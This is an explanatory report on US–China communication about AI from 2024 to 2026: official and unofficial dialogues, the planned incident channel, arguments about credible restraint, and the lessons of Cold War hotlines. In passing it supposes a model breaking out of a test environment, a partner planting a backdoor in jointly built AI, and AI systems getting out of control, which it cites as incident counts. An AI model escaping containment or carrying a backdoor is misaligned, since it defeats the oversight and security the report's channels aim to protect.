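# Communication between the major AI powers, and whether exchanging information leads developers to restrain themselves

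## What AI powers can tell each other, and how that might lead to restraint

AI powers are countries whose companies or governments build AI models at or near the frontier of capability, currently chiefly the United States and China. Governments, companies and scientists in these countries all exchange information about AI. The United States and China compete hard, but since 2024 their governments have also talked intermittently about the dangers of what they are building. Supporters of such talks hope that shared information will make developers more careful, while others worry that news of a rival's progress will make everyone hurry. The effect depends largely on what kind of information is shared and whether the recipient has any reason to believe it.

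### How the two powers stand in late 2026

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some measures now show a smaller gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A public model from the American company Anthropic had reached the same score 93 days earlier. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they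 can both be right. Both also count only released models, and a laboratory may have a better one that it hasn't released.

Chinese developers work with much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The US government is trying to slow China down by keeping advanced chips scarce there, even while the two governments talk. It has required export licences for these chips since 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lesser power, so that officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming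 a refusal. The US then tightened its rules for Chinese companies that use American chips in data centres abroad, with effect from 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported the move while President Trump was preparing to meet President Xi.

### Ways of talking

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, government representatives speak for their states. In unofficial talks, or Track 2, the participants are scientists, scholars or former officials who cannot make binding commitments. Track 1.5 talks fall in between, and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes them as unofficial meetings that some government officials attend. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing in August,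 where Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society.

Unofficial talks are useful partly because nobody has to take responsibility for the results. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he describes such talks as a place to explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time to do this themselves. But deniability also lets a government walk away from anything the participants agree on.

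A regular dialogue also differs from an incident channel, which is an agreed line by which one government tells another of a serious AI incident. A dialogue can cover many subjects and survive a few unproductive meetings, while a channel has a single purpose and may be needed at any hour. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a US–China AI dialogue now existed and Washington had proposed a separate notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that such a system would need designated points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents, and procedures for emergencies. Sun thought it could work without strategic trust, because both sides need only accept that they are vulnerable to the same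 things. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told them it would do little to reduce the competition itself. Both may well be right, since a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without changing any developer's plans.

### Four kinds of information

Capability information concerns how advanced a state's or company's AI is. Guest and Williams give several reasons a government might want to keep it secret. If a country is known to be strong in AI-enabled cyber defence, its rivals may invest more in offence or choose to compete in other areas. If rivals learn that the AI systems helping to run its power grid or other critical infrastructure are fragile, they know where to strike. A rival that is more certain of what it faces may also act more boldly.

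The receiver can check some of this information for itself. Soon after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the model's cyber skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models with such skills, a finding that did not rely on Moonshot's own claims. Unreleased models are harder to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current assessments of its abilities are imprecise, lack scientific rigour and are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

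Hazard information, which incident channels exist to carry, concerns the danger of a model, a method or an event. A sender who reports an accident admits a weakness and often reveals a capability too. For example, a state that warns a rival that one of its models broke out of a test environment also reveals that it has a model able to do so. The background to a warning can be even more sensitive. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) observes that estimating what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's infrastructure may take detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival.

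How well the receiver can check a warning depends on where the incident happened. An attack on an outside company leaves a victim with records, but an accident inside a laboratory may leave nothing that an outsider can see. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press did not report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states start with a common definition of an incident and rules on who should learn what. Even then, a government might be able to confirm a warning it received, but it could not infer from silence that nothing had gone wrong.

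Safety methods are techniques for testing models and making them safer, and developers can share them without sharing the models. The sender's concern is that a method may make the rival's AI more capable as well as safer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model easier to steer, and so more useful for almost anything, including attack. Guest and Williams add that safety research into the inner workings of models seems to have helped developers build systems that can take in longer texts.

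Bucknall and colleagues describe four kinds of danger in working with a rival on AI safety. Joint work could advance the most capable AI worldwide, help a lagging rival catch up with the leader, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let a malicious partner plant a backdoor in something both sides use. Of the four research areas they compare, they find verification mechanisms, which are technical means of confirming claims about an AI system, and shared protocols relatively safe. Shared infrastructure and joint model evaluations look harder to do safely.

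A receiver can usually check whether a safety method works by trying it on its own models, but a successful test does not show that the sender uses the method.

Intentions are what a government or company plans to do, such as holding back a model until it has passed certain tests. Announcing a plan reveals few technical secrets, although it may tell a rival how much time it has to catch up. It is hard, however, for the rival to know whether to believe the announcement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a very demanding case, in which the United States gets far ahead and promises not to use its AI to threaten the survival of other countries. If the promise rested on limits built into the AI itself, a rival would have to be satisfied that the American systems it knew about lacked either the ability or the tendency to make such threats, and that there were no powerful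 systems it did not know about. Ruling out unknown systems might mean tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States. Even a sincere promise may not last, because officials leave office and people who mean well today may want something different once they hold overwhelming power.

### Why a free promise is weak evidence

Self-regulation means that developers set and keep limits that no law requires. Self-restraint is narrower, and means that a developer delays, limits or gives up something it could have done and gained from. For example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) might publish a careful safety policy and follow it fully. If the policy never changes what the company does, the company has practiced self-regulation but not self-restraint.

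International relations scholars call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer really means to hold back. If sincere and insincere developers would all make the same promise, hearing it should leave the estimate at 30 per cent. Now suppose the promise requires a sacrifice, so that every sincere developer makes it but only one in five insincere ones does. The estimate then rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68 per cent, because insincere developers are less likely to make the promise.

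Patell and Guest show why a visible sacrifice may not make a state's promise of restraint credible. If the prize for being first is large enough, an aggressive state will make the same sacrifice as a restrained one, wait until it has won, and then break its word. The earlier sacrifice doesn't affect that later choice. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise could affect it, such as a ruined reputation or the loss of assets the state has placed in escrow, but the penalty would have to outweigh the prize.

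That is the hardest case, though. Real governments are unsure whether anyone will gain such a lead, and Patell and Guest think more modest assurances could then be enough to calm them. They class private assurances as cheap talk, but they think officials who keep stressing the same aims over years give some evidence of what their government wants. They also think regular meetings give governments a chance to negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices.

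Their analysis is about states, but companies make most of the decisions about what to train and release. Foreign governments may see less separation between the two. Patell and Guest cite work on Chinese military researchers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. An American company's promise may therefore reassure a foreign government only if that government also trusts Washington.

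### From information to restraint, and the other way

Information can lead both sides to the same belief about a danger. If a developer learns that a method is likely to harm its own country or company, it has a reason to stop using it even if its rivals don't. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

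Reassurance can lead to restraint by reducing fear of the other side. A developer may be cutting corners only because it thinks its rival is doing so, and could slow down if it learned otherwise. The Open Skies Treaty provided this kind of reassurance about armies by letting countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. There may be room for similar reassurance in AI, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a developer has to be able to check what it is told, since otherwise it has only its rival's promise.

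Peers and the public can pressure a developer once they know what it has done or pledged to do. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 13 more companies had a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, which outsiders could hold them to.

Sharing safety methods can reduce the work of adopting them. A precaution that would take a developer six months of research may take very little effort if someone else has already done the work. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accident on either side would have endangered both.

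News of a rival's progress can instead speed everyone up. Time and money spent on reducing risk can't be used to make a model more capable, so a developer that feels a competitor closing in is tempted to cut back on safety. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom in both safety practice and regulation. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the pressure on American rivals had intensified when Chinese models made major advances in mid-2026.

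Secrecy would not reliably solve this problem. Guest and Williams note that developers may race hardest when they overestimate each other, in which case accurate information could calm them down. But they doubt that more disclosure would reliably correct such mistakes, and formal models of races give conflicting results about its effect. It's also hard to share only the information that encourages restraint, because a warning that a new kind of model is dangerous also reveals that it can be built.

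Judging whether an exchange led to restraint requires knowing what information passed, who acted on it, and whether anyone held back from something they would otherwise have done. Meetings and joint statements often show what information passed. It is harder to find out who acted on it, because the official who hears a warning is seldom the person who decides whether to train or release a model. It is hardest to establish whether anyone held back, because that depends on what they would have done without the exchange. A government that promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons gives something up only if it would otherwise have let machines share the decision, and a company that says it delayed a model for safety may have been short of chips anyway.

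## Talks between the US and Chinese governments, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held only two publicly known formal sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The two countries' agreements on AI came instead from their presidents, who have discussed it at several summits. These agreements consist of one sentence on nuclear weapons and a short paragraph providing for a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

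### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi decided to start an official AI dialogue when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the risks of AI and how the world should govern it. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, led the Chinese one. The two sides published no joint text. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

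In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva session with producing this agreement. The session may well have helped, but its timing doesn't prove it, because senior officials from both countries also met outside the AI dialogue that year.

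The United States gave up little by agreeing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for those decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. China had made no comparable joint commitment with Washington, so the United States probably learned more about China's intentions than China learned about American ones. But neither side explained what human control requires. A president could personally make the final decision while relying on an AI system that had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

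Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, has suggested building on the statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and by working out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and so wants the two governments to agree to rule out particular uses.

### Two years without a session

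The Geneva talks had no second round, even after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan that October. According to aisafetychina, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for reviving the official dialogue. A month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

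Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the dialogue. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo said the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, but he gave no agenda.

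The two sides seem to have had different agendas. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminal groups. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, remarks that bear more on how developers build models than on who gets hold of them. Bessent's aim is also awkward for China, because many of its leading companies release open-weight models.

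Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about 18.

### New York, and why the Treasury leads

The New York session took place on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of US-China trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also taking part, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which has only one sentence about AI. The whole meeting lasted eight hours, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), but it isn't clear how much of that time went to AI. Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

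The Treasury secretary speaks for the United States on AI safety, probably because Bessent and He already ran the trade talks, which gave the two governments a working channel between senior officials. In Geneva, diplomats and national security officials had conducted the talks. China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, in a briefing carried by Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry also said the two sides would stay in touch on follow-up work through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

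The arrangement gives AI the attention of a Chinese vice-premier, which a meeting of technical officials might not get. But Bessent doesn't control the two American bodies whose work matters most to the talks. CAISI, which tests models, and the bureau that writes the export rules for chips are both in the Commerce Department. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent had aired differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions and later played them down. A Chinese negotiator therefore has some reason to wonder how far Bessent can commit the rest of the US government.

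### One agreement in two versions

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the White House's paragraph on AI and the English version of China's paragraph, from the State Council. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) carried the Chinese-language version as the seventh of eight outcomes.

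| | White House | China, in English | China, in Chinese (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | China–US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree[d] on the establishment of" | both sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
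| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | in November this year |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree[d] to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | both sides agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the intelligence sound fake. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese government kept its usual term in both languages. The difference probably doesn't affect what the dialogue covers, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could still confuse readers of a technical document, because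 researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

The two governments also chose different verbs, with the White House treating the dialogue as already existing and the Chinese government describing an agreement to set it up. Both still referred to a "next" exchange, presumably because they counted the New York session as the first. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording about the date but not the Chinese wording.

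The two governments described the incident channel in almost the same words, and both said only that they had agreed to create it. Neither defined an incident, said who would run the dialogue, or specified what either side would have to disclose. A promise to exchange views is easy to keep because each government can decide how much to tell the other.

The Chinese and American militaries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists this promise separately from the eight outcomes and does not connect it to AI.

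### Shenzhen and the session due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", along with ways of keeping human judgement in command.

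The exchange was still only a plan, and only the American side had described it that way. At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported no answer from him on testing. If the exchange happens, it would be the first known case of the two governments sharing safety methods with each other through official talks.

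Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker because it comes from Bessent's interview. Xi's public appeal for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

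Bessent's own descriptions of the understanding also varied, as AsiaOne's report shows. He said in one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in others he limited the rule to "major" military actions or operations. Armies make thousands of small decisions a day about routes, supplies and surveillance, and the broad version would require human involvement in all of them. The narrow version might let a drone choose its own target in a minor skirmish. Even in a major attack, an officer who spent a few seconds approving an AI-generated list of targets could arguably count as involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

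It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as pending. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, still had a caption saying the next dialogue would be in November. No known report describes a separate session, names any attendees or gives a result.

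Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' own meeting as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House's "next exchange" probably meant that meeting. If so, the governments kept the promise, but the two leaders had many other things to discuss, and the technical exchange Bessent had described may not have begun.

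Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Tariffs may take up much of the meeting, because the two countries still have to finalise cuts in import duties on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and settle the future of their tariff truce.

### Chips and copied models

The Chinese delegation in Geneva had complained about American restrictions, and the United States has since tried to keep that dispute out of the talks. According to Huxiu, Greer said that export controls on chips were not on the agenda in New York. In the wider trade negotiations, the Board of Trade that the presidents set up in May deals with "non-sensitive goods", which CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interpreted as excluding advanced chips, AI and export controls.

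Meanwhile, the restrictions have grown. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its latest limits, including limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Bessent defended them the day after the meeting, in the same interview in which he praised the understanding on military AI. He said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own.

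Keeping chips off the agenda has probably helped the talks survive, since a new export rule doesn't have to count as breaking an agreement between the two sides. But it also leaves each government with less to offer. China most wants the chip controls loosened, and the United States would presumably want something substantial in return, such as limits on what Chinese developers release. With the controls excluded, the negotiators are left mostly with promises that require little of either side.

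American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a large number of answers collected from a stronger one. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo shortly before the summit accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. According to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on 8 September. China responded to the charge, and its delegation still came to New York 12 days later.

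The accusations have not stopped the talks, but they may limit what the two sides can exchange. A written method for testing a model gives a rival little to distil. But if the rival's experts could run thousands of questions through an unreleased model, the rival could use the answers as training data. An American company that already believes Chinese developers are copying its models would have good reason to refuse that access.

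### The arguments over talking

Some of the opposition concerns legitimacy. Kratsios supports dialogue with China but insists that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and he rejects anything resembling "a globalist scheme of control". The September agreement is far from such a scheme, since it creates no rules and no body to enforce them.

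Chinese officials and scholars worry more that two countries will settle matters that all countries should decide. In September, a reporter asked Guo whether China was changing its position, given that the new arrangement looked closer to the narrow safety talks the US prefers. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers and must include poorer countries.

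Diao Daming of Renmin University takes a more favourable view, arguing in China Youth Daily's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) that the two AI powers have both the ability and the responsibility to manage the technology, and that their dialogue could drive the wider global effort. This seems right for a narrow matter such as warning each other of accidents, which needs nobody else's consent. It is harder to accept if the two begin setting standards that other countries' developers would have to follow.

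A second worry is that talks will slow the leading country down. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent answers that cooperation can be limited to subjects on which the two countries aren't competing. On this view, requiring a human in a major military operation wouldn't slow the United States in the race for better models.

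So far the talks have not delayed American developers, because the published agreements don't require anyone to wait. That could change if the two governments also discussed tests before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants them to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. A common requirement might lead developers to restrain themselves, and for that reason Trump's objection would apply to it.

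Some people worry that a rival would use shared safety knowledge for other purposes. Kratsios's accusation of large-scale theft lends some support to that concern. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a broad framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and would limit cooperation to narrow areas where both countries face the same risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on how to evaluate safety, a shared vocabulary, and exercises in which each side works through the same imagined crisis. These would reveal much less than joint work on a model, but the crisis exercises could still show a rival how a government would react in an emergency.

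Either side could also use AI safety to pursue other goals. Washington might fear that China will offer cooperation in return for chips, but Greer's refusal to discuss export controls rules that out for now. China could still link AI to tariffs, which the same two men negotiate, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Cai worries that the United States will use "AI security" to justify restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. She also says that China would not accept assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The incident channel has already raised this problem, since Huxiu reports that the two sides disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

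The best argument for talks may be that they could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Xiao warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Huxiu describes a related error, citing a CNN report from 18 September. During the conflict with Iran in the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot that produced a report wrongly stating that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces had begun preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found the error.

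Huxiu suggests that this episode led to the incident channel, because the New York talks took place two days after CNN published the story. The dates are weak evidence, since Trump and Xi had agreed four months earlier to hold AI talks. A line to Beijing probably would not have prevented the error either, since an American caught it by checking another American's work. The line would have been more useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because Washington would then have needed to explain quickly what had happened, and China would have needed some reason to believe the explanation.

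Bessent and Xiao also both point to the danger from groups outside either government. A criminal gang with a powerful model could attack hospitals or banks in either country, so both countries would benefit from keeping such models away from criminals. But this might mean asking Chinese companies to stop publishing some of their best models, and Cai lists open-source models among the things that security concerns should not be used to restrict. Neither government mentioned proliferation in its September text on AI.

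These disputes reflect a disagreement about what makes a country safe. Cai argues that without shared guardrails, the United States and China may both become less secure the harder each seeks security through a technological lead. Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, holds that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. Two governments with these views can still exchange warnings, but they would find it much harder to agree that either should hold back a model, because in Bessent's view a delay by an American developer would make the United States less safe.

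## The US–China incident channel and the hotlines that preceded it

Neither government has published rules for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not say who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The statements also set no deadline for a reply. The presidents met in Shenzhen soon afterwards, but nothing made public since then has settled these points.

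China has been slower than the United States to commit publicly. After the New York talks, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to ifeng. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether that was true. Yicai reported in *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？外交部回应* (2026) that Guo pointed to China's earlier statement on the trade talks and suggested asking the department responsible. The Chinese government confirmed the channel two days later, but Huxiu observed on 28 September that China had still not clearly taken responsibility for running its end.

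Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that makes rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification. The United States has tried several such arrangements with Moscow and Beijing, and their history is the best available evidence of how an AI channel would fare.

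### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the State Department. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent his telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. By the end of the crisis Moscow was broadcasting its messages on public radio because that was faster.

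The two governments opened a direct line the following August. Each side sent typed messages in its own language, which gave translators an exact wording to work from and leaders time to think. The leaders first made serious use of it in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled discovering only then, almost four years after the line opened, that it ended at the Pentagon, and having someone patch it through to the White House.

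On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin what the aircraft were for, before Soviet forces could mistake them for an American entry into the war. This is close to the best case for an incident channel, because Soviet forces could see the aircraft and the explanation fitted what they saw.

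Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Both sides answered messages quickly in these crises, but the answers could be false.

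A 1971 agreement came closer to what Trump and Xi have in mind, because it listed the events that required notice. Each government had to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. Each government had to give advance notice of any test launch that would send a missile beyond its own territory towards the other country.

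Governments sent warnings when they had little chance of hiding an accident. When an explosion crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 off Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about it and said that its nuclear weapons posed no danger. Governments were less open about false alarms that only one side could see. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Brezhnev learned of it after the press did, and complained to Carter. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported American missile launches, and Moscow kept the error secret for years. It is debatable whether the 1971 agreement covered a fault in a country's own computers, and the government that had to decide also had a reason to hide the fault.

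Moscow was also slow after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, making no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Later that year governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify any country that radiation from an accident might reach, and to give the accident's time, place and likely cause. Under the convention, states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

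The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine traffic. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a secure line, staffed day and night, for short formatted messages about arms control agreements. Under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices in 12 years, or nearly six a day. Staff who exchange messages every day know that the equipment works and that somebody is at the other end.

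But the traffic depended on the treaty. Russia stopped most of the notices after suspending its participation in New START in February 2023, although it said it would go on announcing missile launches under an older agreement. The centres' one venture into computer security was less encouraging than their work on missiles. In 2013 the two presidents agreed to let the centres carry messages about cyber incidents, with the aim of clearing up misunderstandings. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the arrangement to accuse Russia of interfering in the American election and warn it against doing so. Russia denied the accusation.

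### Calls that Beijing did not take

American officials have often found nobody in Beijing willing to talk during an emergency. The two countries agreed in 1998 to set up a hotline between their leaders. But when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week.

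On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Ambassador Joseph Prueher spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take the calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

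The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. The equipment was working, but China refused in protest and later said that the shooting had created the wrong atmosphere for a call.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites another explanation for such silences, from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University. Freeman says that junior officers in China have little freedom to deal with Americans on their own initiative, and that nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If Freeman is right, a better hotline would make little difference, because the delay comes from consultations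 in Beijing.

More hopefully, China gave the United States some advance notice in September 2024 before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. A planned test is much easier to announce than an accident, because officials can agree on the message beforehand and nobody has to admit a mistake. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the recent emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has had to use those mechanisms in an AI emergency yet.

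### What should trigger a notice

Bessent has spoken of incidents that could threaten national security, but the two sides already disagree about who would decide whether an incident does. According to AI Safety in China, the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong wants reporting to be reciprocal and limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and dangers to critical infrastructure.

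A low reporting threshold could overwhelm the channel. Huxiu cites a count by the British research group CLTR of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems got out of control. Reporting each one would have meant about ten notices a day. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled more than half that many a day, but their messages mostly concerned things the receiver expected. Notices of AI incidents would be unexpected, and someone would need to investigate each one. With a high threshold, officials might spend the hours when a notice would be most useful arguing over whether an incident qualified.

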